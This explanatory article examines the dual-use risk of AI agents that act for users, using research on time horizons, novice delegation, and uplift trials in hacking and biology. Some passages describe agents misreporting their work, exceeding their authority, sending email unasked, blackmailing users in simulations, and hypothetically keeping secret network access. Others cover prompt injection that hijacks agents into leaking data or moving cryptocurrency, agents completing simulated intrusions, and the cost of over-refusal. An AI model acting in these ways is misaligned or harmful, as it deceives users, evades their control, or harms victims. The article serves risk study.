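# Dual-use risk of AI agents that act on users' behalf

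## What makes an agent that acts for its user dual-use?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, instead of only answering questions. People give agents work that they could not do themselves. For example, a shop owner who has never programmed can ask for a stock-control program and get one. Policymakers call a technology dual-use when it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The dual-use risk of AI agents is that they could also help people who lack a skill and would use it to harm others.

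Suppose a dentist who knows little about computer networks is worried about a break-in and asks an agent to find the weak points in the network that holds the practice's patient records. If a stranger who knows just as little made the same request about the same network, the agent would do much the same work and could well produce the same list. The dentist will pay someone to fix the weak points on the list, while the stranger may use it to steal the records.

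### From answering to acting

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which on its own only produces text. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes the "scaffolding" that developers build around the model, usually a simple program that connects it to the outside world. The model receives a goal and writes an instruction, such as to open a web page or run some code. The scaffolding carries out the instruction and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next step. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck.

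What an agent can do to the world also depends on its tools and its configuration, which Stein (2026) distinguishes in *How are AI agents used?* Tools set the range of possible actions. ChatGPT, for example, cannot access a user's Google Drive unless the user enables a tool that connects to it. Configuration sets how much the agent does without asking. The user of a coding agent can require approval for each step or let it complete a long series of steps from a single prompt.

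Chatbots and agents differ by degree. Toner and colleagues describe systems as more or less agentic according to how complex their goals are, how complex a setting they can handle, how far they make and revise their own plans, and whether they act directly or only advise. Their example of computer intrusion shows why acting directly matters so much for dual-use risk. A chatbot that advises a hacker affects the world only through what the hacker does with the advice. A system that plans and carries out the whole intrusion from one high-level instruction is far more agentic, even if it uses the same language model.

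Delegation means giving an agent a goal and the authority to act on it, while leaving the steps to the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user gives up discretion along with the labor, because instructions such as "fix a piece of code" leave open how to do it. This is convenient for an expert, but it matters more to a non-expert, who doesn't know the steps. If a dentist asks a chatbot how professionals inspect a network, even an excellent answer leaves the dentist to install the right software, make sense of its output and notice when something has gone wrong. Many people would give up. With an agent, the dentist only has to write a sentence and grant some access, and the agent supplies the know-how and does the work.

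*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names two benefits of agents that act for their users: users can complete tasks beyond their own skills, and they can offload tasks they already know how to do, more cheaply and on a larger scale. Both benefits extend to harmful tasks, so a novice can carry out ones that were beyond their skills, and an experienced criminal can carry out more of them.

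The tools people connect to agents have also shifted toward taking action. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyze it and those that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money. The share of use going to tools that change something, measured by downloads, rose from 27 to 65 percent over the period. Downloads do not show whether anyone ran the tool, and 90 percent of them were for software work, so the figures mainly show a trend among programmers.

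### How long a task an agent can finish

Delegation is a concern only if agents can complete their tasks, and until recently they mostly could not. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington. It reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Long tasks were especially difficult because the chance of failure grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake will complete a hundred-step task only 37 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, it will complete the task 90 percent of the time. Real agents correct some of their errors, but this compounding is why a modest gain in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible.

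METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In its usual form the curve is

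p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon: the length of task at which the agent has an even chance. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon. With β equal to 1, for instance, the agent reaches 80 percent success only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. In November 2026 METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that take people far longer. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on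 the update, recent models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

These horizons are based on how long tasks take people, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of a working week does not mean that an agent works alone for a week. The human testers also came to each task as a newly hired contractor would, so the horizons do not show that agents match an employee who knows the firm. The human times are uncertain too, and in the new set they are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the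 usual spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of twelve hours, like that of Opus 4.6, could then be anywhere from about 5 hours to 28. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

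A more serious challenge concerns what the tasks leave out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. Naam finds that, at 80 percent success, the horizon extrapolated from the benchmark is 33 times the real-world horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as roughly 16 minutes and 9 minutes. METR's own new tasks provide similar evidence, since its staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for its research good enough to use.

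So agents are much stronger where a result can be checked than where someone has to judge it. A way into the dentist's network either works or doesn't, so searching for one is closer to METR's tasks than to the messy office work in Naam's data. An even chance of success is also more useful to the stranger than to the dentist. The dentist needs to find every weakness, because missing one leaves the records exposed, while the stranger needs only one and can try other practices if the agent finds none at this one. If the agent has an independent 50 percent chance of getting into each of five networks, it has a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one.

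### Two meanings of "dual use"

The European Union's export control law, Regulation 2021/821, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". It expressly includes items that can be used for the design, development, production or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The US Export Administration Regulations use the term for items with "both commercial and military or proliferation applications", where proliferation means the spread of such weapons. These rules mainly control the movement of listed items across borders, and governments have disputed how far they should apply to AI models.

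In the life sciences, the contrast is between benefit and harm, whether the user is an individual or an army. The US government's 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern" covered research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The concern is as much with knowledge as with the goods people ship.

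The dentist's case fits the life-science meaning of dual-use but barely fits the military one, as neither the dentist nor the stranger has anything to do with a war. The two meanings are not fully separate, since the EU regulation also controls cyber-surveillance items because of their use in internal repression. But for agents that act on behalf of ordinary people, the life-science meaning, fitness for both beneficial and harmful purposes, is more useful.

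Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, brought the term into AI policy. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), and can be applied in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. The order's three examples were "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses; and permitting the evasion of human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its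 developer had added safeguards against such uses.

The order's list of risks is somewhat mixed. A model could evade human control without a harmful user, so that risk doesn't fit well under "use". The clause about non-experts makes explicit an idea that older definitions leave implicit, that a technology can be dangerous because of whom it makes capable. The order also defined models rather than agents. A model that can reach only a calendar poses quite different risks from the same model with a command line and a browser, and a definition based on size and performance does not distinguish them.

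### Does the label mean anything for a general-purpose tool?

One may fairly object that "dual-use" is an empty description of an agent that acts for its user, since kitchen knives and telephones also serve good and bad ends. If an agent can do nearly anything a person can do at a computer, some of what it does will be harmful. Regulators can't act on a word that applies to everything.

The term "dual-use" fits particular tasks better than the agent as a whole. It matters for tasks where the same skill serves both helpful and harmful ends, and where lack of that skill had been preventing the harm. Writing a threatening letter takes the same skill as writing a friendly one, but nearly every adult can already do it, so an agent adds little to a single threat. If a weapon requires a closely guarded material, expert help adds less than it otherwise would, because the material is still out of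 reach. Finding the weak points in a network meets both conditions. Defenders and intruders look for the same flaws, and most people who might want to read a dentist's files have never learned how to get at them. Without an agent, they would have to study for a long time or hire an expert, who could ask whose network it was.

The reply needs two qualifications. First, people who already have the skill to do harm have often been limited by time, and an agent removes that limit as well. Writing ten thousand threatening letters, each fitted to its recipient, used to be much harder than writing one. Second, lack of skill is rarely the only restraint, because conscience and the fear of getting caught stop many people who are capable of harm. The dual-use label therefore indicates where extra harm is possible. How much follows depends on uplift, which researchers have to measure by comparing how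 well people do the task with AI and with the best means they would otherwise have.

### Misuse and other ways agents cause harm

Misuse occurs when an agent's own user uses it for a harmful purpose. Shavit and colleagues call this abuse and distinguish it from failure, where the agent does its job badly, and vulnerability, where an attacker takes over the agent. The stranger's request is misuse if the stranger means to rob the practice. The dentist's request could also end badly, but it isn't misuse.

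If the dentist's agent knocked out the appointment system during its testing, that would be an accident. Mittal and colleagues found 4,367 Reddit posts in which users described agents behaving unexpectedly, for instance by exceeding their authority or misreporting what they had done. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. Non-experts would presumably find them even harder to notice.

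Or suppose someone plants instructions on a web page, and the agent follows them and sends the patient list to an outsider. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A third party has hijacked the agent, and the dentist is a victim. Stein counts such cases as misuse, citing criminals who manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is reasonable for assessing what an agent's tools expose it to, but less helpful for assessing dual use, which concerns what a user can get an agent to do.

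An agent may also pursue an aim that neither its user nor an intruder gave it, which researchers call misalignment. Stein mentions simulations in which agents blackmailed their users. The dentist's agent would be misaligned if it secretly kept a way into the network for itself.

Distinguishing misuse from accidents, hijacking and unrequested goals matters because remedies for the others can make misuse more effective. Shavit and colleagues use "user-alignment" for a system's tendency to follow the goals its user sets. Greater user-alignment reduces accidents and makes an agent less likely to pursue goals nobody gave it. If the agent also ignores instructions from anyone else, it is harder to hijack. But this doesn't prevent misuse, because an agent that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to people with harmful aims as well as to those with legitimate ones.

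Some cases fall between the categories. For example, the dentist might tell an agent to win back patients from a rival practice, and the agent might choose to do so by posting false reviews of the rival. Whether that is misuse depends on what the dentist knew, expected or avoided asking. The instruction alone is often not enough to decide, because the dentist left the steps to the agent.

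## What do people without the skills gain by delegating?

Delegating to an agent helps a non-expert only if the work comes out right, and that depends partly on what the non-expert already knows. The shop owner who wants a stock-control program can't write one, but knows how stock moves through the shop and will notice if the program counts returned goods as sold. The dentist can't inspect a network and doesn't know what a well-protected one looks like. Even if an agent does equally good work for both, the shop owner is better able to use it.

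Most of the measured benefits come from programming, where agents spread first and where companies can observe what their users do.

### Programming without being a programmer

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. No researcher read the transcripts, so the results depend on how a Claude model classified them. The model could infer the user's occupation in about 70 percent of sessions, using clues such as file names and vocabulary. Its instructions were not to treat coding itself as a sign of a programming job, so a lawyer who built a script to flag missing contract clauses counted as a lawyer.

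The model then judged whether users had achieved their goals. "Verified success" also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Finally, the model rated how much users knew about the task by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python, but who specified the reconciliation rules and caught a case that the script got wrong, would rate as an expert.

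| Group of users | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations (sessions that produced code) | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations (sessions that produced code) | 29% | 88% |
| Novices in the task | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert in the task | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Occupation made little difference. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software workers, and managers did slightly better. Knowledge of the task mattered more, even when Anthropic compared only sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject was nearly as good as mastery. In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, novices reached verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Novices gave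 up without any code written in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

These figures probably overstate how much a complete outsider can do, because occupation is a poor guide to skill. A scientist or financial analyst who opens a coding agent may have been programming for years. The figures may also exaggerate how badly novices do. Saving changes in a version-control system and running tests are programmers' habits, so a novice's working program could easily lack the evidence needed to count as a verified success. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcript, and a user whom the agent keeps correcting will tend to look both inexpert and unsuccessful. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code, and it had no comparison group working without an agent.

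### Working outside one's own field

OpenAI has published similar data on Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), reports 137-fold growth among non-developers since August 2025 for individual accounts and 189-fold for organizational ones.

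This growth started from a very small base. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 percent of the individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex used Codex in a four-week period, and that knowledge workers made up only about 20 percent of Codex users in June 2026. The label "non-developer" is also misleading, because Johnston and colleagues assigned it by what people mostly asked Codex to do. A shop owner who used Codex only to build a stock-control program would count as a developer. The fast-growing group is people who use Codex mainly for things like documents and spreadsheets, whether or not they can program.

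OpenAI's own staff offer a better sign of people working beyond their skills. More than a quarter of the work that employees in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, but those employees had training sessions, unlimited use and plenty of engineers nearby.

People are also handing over larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of work rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. These figures measure what people asked for, and the paper has no figures on how often Codex succeeded. The Next Web noted that every statistic in the paper comes from a company with a financial interest in the product.

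Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, examined what people produced by following 5,346 developers over 28 months on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code by the first change that listed the agent as co-author, and compared adopters with developers who had not yet adopted it. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The number of languages new to the developer rose by 1.2, about four times the usual monthly number. Developers who had kept to a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists.

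Quispe and Xu caution that a Python programmer who could now deliver a project in another language, such as Rust, had not necessarily learned to write it. They also caution that Claude Code may not have caused the increase in languages, because someone who decides to build something in Rust may install Claude Code to do it. About two-thirds of the increase remained when they removed every change that Claude Code had co-authored. The increase therefore wasn't just the agent's own output, but the decision to start a new project could also explain what remained.

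Even if the agent caused the whole increase, the increase was among programmers who were moving into neighboring languages and already knew how to break a project into parts and test it. In Quispe and Xu's economic model, delegated work is worth nothing to a developer who can't specify and verify it.

### Why some beginners gain so little

Some evidence suggests, however, that beginners gain little from using AI to write code. For a paper in *Science*, Simone Daniotti of Utrecht University and colleagues trained a model to detect AI-written code and analyzed more than 30 million Python contributions by about 160,000 developers. The university's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, but only the experienced ones became more productive.

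The data end in 2024, however, and Quispe and Xu date the arrival of mass-market coding agents to between November 2024 and May 2025. The beginners were mostly using tools that suggested code, which they then had to read, fit into their program and repair. Agents take over that work, so the finding provides little evidence about what beginners gain by delegating.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that allows a more direct comparison. After taking a quiz on web programming, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, which they had to adapt themselves.

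Students who had done well on the quiz built more accurate websites than weaker students when using the chatbot, but not when using the agent. Agent users were faster and more accurate overall, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, and the weaker students among them understood the least. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did little better than the others despite starting from better code, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage.

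"Novice" is relative here, since participants averaged more than five years of coding experience. The instructions also spared the novices a lot of thinking by listing exactly what the game had to do, and 79 percent of the prompts to the agent copied items from that list. Students only had to click on the board to check the result. The only other skill the task required was writing the code, which the agent did.

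Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, used a task that left more to the user. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers and data scientists, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Everyone had the same agent and 30 minutes. The data did not record who had left, which the researchers disclosed in the instructions. Left to itself, the agent would use certain columns to make up a rule for who counted as leaving, then predict departures from those same columns. The resulting model was worthless, even though it scored above 90 percent accuracy.

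Six of the 12 novices finished with a program that ran to completion and produced example outputs, compared with two of the eight experts. But 11 of the 15 notebooks with a trained model had the circular flaw. Two experts noticed it in their own work, and no novices did. Only one of ten novices could explain what information the model used, compared with four of seven experts. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but could not answer any of the questions about them.

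With only 20 participants, this study is better evidence of how delegation goes wrong than of how often. Experts had trouble too. Three of the eight showed no understanding of what they had produced, including one who had handed everything to several agents and run out of time to review it. The contrast with the tic-tac-toe experiment still explains much of the disagreement about beginners. An agent can replace the skill of doing a task, but it is much less able to replace the skills of specifying what is wanted and checking the result. Novices do well when someone else has written the specification and the result is easy to see, or when, like the shop owner, they already know the subject. They do badly when the work has a flaw that only an expert would think to look for.

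The Claude Code sessions fit this explanation. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Experts got more work out of the same agent because they knew what to ask for. A typical instruction from an expert led to twelve actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice.

### Checking what the agent did

Agents' own accounts of their work make checking harder. Mittal and colleagues sorted failures described by Reddit users and found that in about a tenth of them, the agent reported something it had not done. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. A participant in their follow-up study said they dealt with a different failure by reading every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. Reading every change is sensible for software engineers, who made up 45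 percent of the participants, but it doesn't help people who can't understand the changes.

Confidence is not a good substitute for skill. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who trusted agents more at the outset were much more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but the work was no better. One designer who distrusted the agent was miserable throughout, knowing too little to do the task alone or to judge the agent's attempt.

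Users also have to specify what the agent may do without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer. One task was to have it write and send an email to a professor. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without showing them first. One had explicitly told it to send the email and still expected it to stop. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not gone ahead.

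The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The lowest average was for choosing which version of an assignment to submit, although a mistake there could have lowered their grade. They could check the agent's choice before acting on it, but nobody could take back the email. The students were used to computers, though new to delegation, so people with less technical experience may be even less able to foresee what an agent will do.

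### Benefits outside programming

There is less evidence for other kinds of work. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) used data from the AI company Perplexity to compare its agent, Computer, with its search product. They matched sessions that began with nearly identical requests and estimated that the agent cut the time to complete a task from 269 minutes to 36. People also used the agent more often for work outside their own occupation. Its users expressed dissatisfaction 55 percent less often, but someone working in an unfamiliar field may not recognize poor results.

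*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that three AI models with basic tools completed 50 to 64 percent of everyday errands, such as shopping or writing to other people. With software that helped them follow through, the rate was about 70 percent. The users were simulated, so these figures don't show what any person gained.

People with disabilities are a special case, because many of them know exactly what they want done but can't easily get a computer to do it. Blind people typically use a screen reader, which reads out the screen one item at a time, with programs designed for people who can see the screen and use a mouse. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to use on their own computers for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications.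 The agent fully completed 52.5 percent of the commands and partly completed another 34 percent, for which it finished about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average.

The agent did well at simple changes, such as inserting a table, and worse when it had to find a hidden menu or keep track of several requirements. Once it wrongly told a user that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins. A mistake like that is a particular problem for someone who turned to the agent because searching the menus is slow. Some participants kept the agent away from banking and passwords, and some gave up on whole types of task after repeated failures. More capable models have since replaced GPT-5, so the success rate is probably out of date. Kodandaram and colleagues also didn't measure how the participants would have managed without the agent.

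*From Struggle to Success* (2026) tested AI guidance instead of delegation. Screen-reader users attempted unfamiliar computer tasks with an AI system that guided them, and similar tasks with their usual tools, which included search engines and chatbots. They completed an average of 1.5 out of 2 tasks with the guidance and 0.5 without it. Disabled users can therefore get some of the benefits of AI without handing over the task.

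OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of weekly Codex users among companies' legal staff has grown 108-fold since February. Yet Codex produced only 1.9 percent of the average legal user's AI output in the organizations that Johnston and colleagues studied. Neither figure measures whether the legal work improved. Legal staff are also experts in law, so their use of Codex is little evidence of what a tenant who can't afford a lawyer would gain.

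It is reasonable to infer from the results in programming that an agent would make a small organization like the dentist's practice more secure, but these studies did not measure security at small organizations. Trials with novices in security and biology have mostly tested how much AI would help the novices do harm.

### What a restriction would cost the dentist

Suppose a developer makes its agent refuse all requests to look for weak points in a network. How much a dentist who wants to check the practice's network loses depends on the next best option. If the practice can afford a professional inspection, the loss may be small, since the professional may well be more thorough than the agent. If it can't, the weak points the agent would have found stay open. A network engineer who got the same refusal could do the inspection by hand. Refusing legitimate work, which developers call over-refusal,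 therefore mainly harms people who can neither do the work themselves nor afford to hire someone who can.

A milder rule would let the agent give advice but not act. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the chatbot group worked under something like this rule, and the weaker students again fell behind the stronger ones. Their chatbot was unusually limited, and the results with screen-reader users suggest that good guidance can recover some of the loss. But the dentist would still have to carry out the advice. Another rule would require the agent to ask before any step that can't be undone. This would inconvenience the dentist very little, and the students in the email study wanted such a rule, but it would hardly slow down the stranger, who would approve each step.

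The dentist's loss also depends on how well the dentist understands the agent's answer. Whoever fixes the network can confirm the weak points on the list but can't tell from it what the agent missed. If the network has four weak points and the agent finds two, a dentist who could never have paid for an inspection still gains, because a thief has two fewer ways in. But if a dentist assumes the list is complete and cancels a professional inspection that would have found all four, the network is left with two weak points that could have been fixed.

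## How much does an agent help an unskilled person do harm?

To measure uplift, researchers usually give the same task to two groups, let only one of them use AI, and subtract:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The success rate without AI is easy to overlook. If the dentist's practice had left its patient records on a public web page, the stranger who wants them could have found them with a search engine. An agent that helped the stranger get them would then provide almost no uplift, even though it might seem to have made the theft possible.

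In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory, including growing human cells and keeping them healthy. Among the novices who could use AI chatbots, 68.8 percent succeeded at this task, compared with 55.3 percent of those who used search engines, videos and other ordinary online sources without AI. The first figure alone would overstate the effect of AI, because about 55 in 100 novices would have succeeded without it. The uplift was 13.5 percentage points, or 13 to 14 more successes per 100 novices. This gap may be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time if AI had no effect.

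Researchers often give such results as ratios instead. Here, the AI group was 1.25 times as likely to succeed. Ratios can make small effects look large. Going from 1 success in 100 to 4 is a fourfold increase but adds only three successes, while going from 50 to 80 is a 1.6-fold increase and adds thirty. The difference in success rates is usually more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. But because researchers recruit the participants, trials can't show how many people would try, including those who would attempt a crime only because an agent made it look easy.

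The right comparison group also depends on the decision being made. A government that wants to know how AI as a whole has affected crime should compare people who have AI with people who don't. A developer deciding whether to release a new agent should compare it with the agents people can already use. If an older agent helps an unskilled person just as much, the new one adds nothing, even if people do far better with either agent than without AI.

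### The same hacking challenges with a chatbot and with an agent

The most direct evidence about agents comes from two studies at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, that used the same hacking challenges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the first, a randomized trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security. Half could use AI chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. Participants had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The challenges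 made up three complete simulated attacks.

The chatbots did not help much. Most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

This result doesn't rule out uplift from chatbots, because a trial of 157 people, split by both skill and access to AI, can easily miss a moderate effect. With 40 novices in each group, say, and completion rates near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points. An 18-point gain would be too small to distinguish from chance, although it would matter a great deal if it were real.

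Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI helped novices mostly at the beginning, by giving them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences could be due to chance. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a chatbot decline to answer at least once, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times.

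The second study, by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to an agent instead of human participants. The agent was Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which anyone could use at the time. It solved every challenge, taking under an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process had stopped responding.

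This retest had no novices and no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift. But in the first trial, almost nobody without AI finished the harder attacks. If novices could get the same results from the agent as the researchers did, the uplift on those attacks would be close to 100 percentage points. To do that, they would have to install Claude Code and notice when it was stuck. If only half managed that, the uplift would still be about 50 points, far more than the first trial found for chatbots on the easiest attack. Sperisen and colleagues expect the installation barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps.

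### How much of the difference was due to delegation?

The RAND studies don't isolate the effect of delegation, because the models improved between them. Opus 4.6 came out several months after the chatbots in the trial and could complete much longer tasks. A novice using it as a chatbot would probably have done better than the novices in the trial, though nobody tested this.

A hacking contest at a US university provides a closer comparison. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 of the 95 competitors, who had 24 hours and an AI chat assistant. The organizers wrote all 17 challenges for the event, so no person or model could have seen the solutions before. Tang and colleagues also ran four kinds of agent on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best combination cost $96.32 and scored 4,900 of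 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

People's prompts limited their results more often than the AI's reasoning did. Experts gave the assistant technical details, while novices left out important context or kept repeating a request, hoping for a better answer. An agent avoids many of these problems because it writes its own instructions, tries them and reads the results. But with the weaker models, every kind of agent did about equally badly. Delegating to an agent helps only once the underlying model is good enough, which may be why the improvement between the two RAND studies was so abrupt.

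The contest also suggests that novices' chances of success vary considerably. Some competitors who knew little about hacking but had solved many security problems with AI achieved competitive scores. Others who knew a moderate amount about hacking but had little experience with AI solved few challenges. A few beginners used the assistant to learn what they were missing and solved problems they could not otherwise have approached, much like the computer science student in the single-person case study *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026). The people who gain most from an agent may therefore be those who already use AI a lot, whatever they know about security. However, the competitors were mostly computing students, so their results are not a good guide to what the general public could do.

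### What the hacking challenges leave out

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the designers choose the target, make sure there is a way in and define what counts as success. Similarly, beginners in the tic-tac-toe experiment did well with an agent because someone else had written the specification. A thief has to choose a victim, recognize which files are worth money, sell them and avoid arrest. Some of that requires criminal experience rather than technical skill, and the RAND studies don't show whether an agent can supply that experience.

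Nobody defended the targets either. Sperisen and colleagues describe them as passive and call for tests in which defenders can detect an attack and respond. They also found that one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on a target. At least one attempt therefore did not start from an untouched system, which slightly weakens the result as a measure of skill. It also suggests a practical danger for victims who clean up only partly after a break-in, because a later attacker could use what remains.

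Despite these limits, Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. An unpatched system is one whose owner has not installed the fix for a known flaw. The evidence supports this claim better than the broader claim that novices can break into anything. Unskilled attackers could already exploit known flaws if someone more skilled had written them a program for it, and an agent can write and run that program on request. A small practice that is slow to install updates would be vulnerable to this kind of attack. Criminals had already used agents in real attacks, but tests like these better show how much of the work an agent can take over.

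### Biology at the bench and on the screen

Novices have not made comparable gains in the laboratory. The 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were mostly undergraduates, and had little or no experience of the techniques. They worked without instruction and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using relatively safe stand-ins. One group had ordinary online sources, and the other also had the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

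Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three central tasks, which was the main measure, as did five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over time, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

With so few completions, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74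 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely for people using the chatbots of mid-2025.

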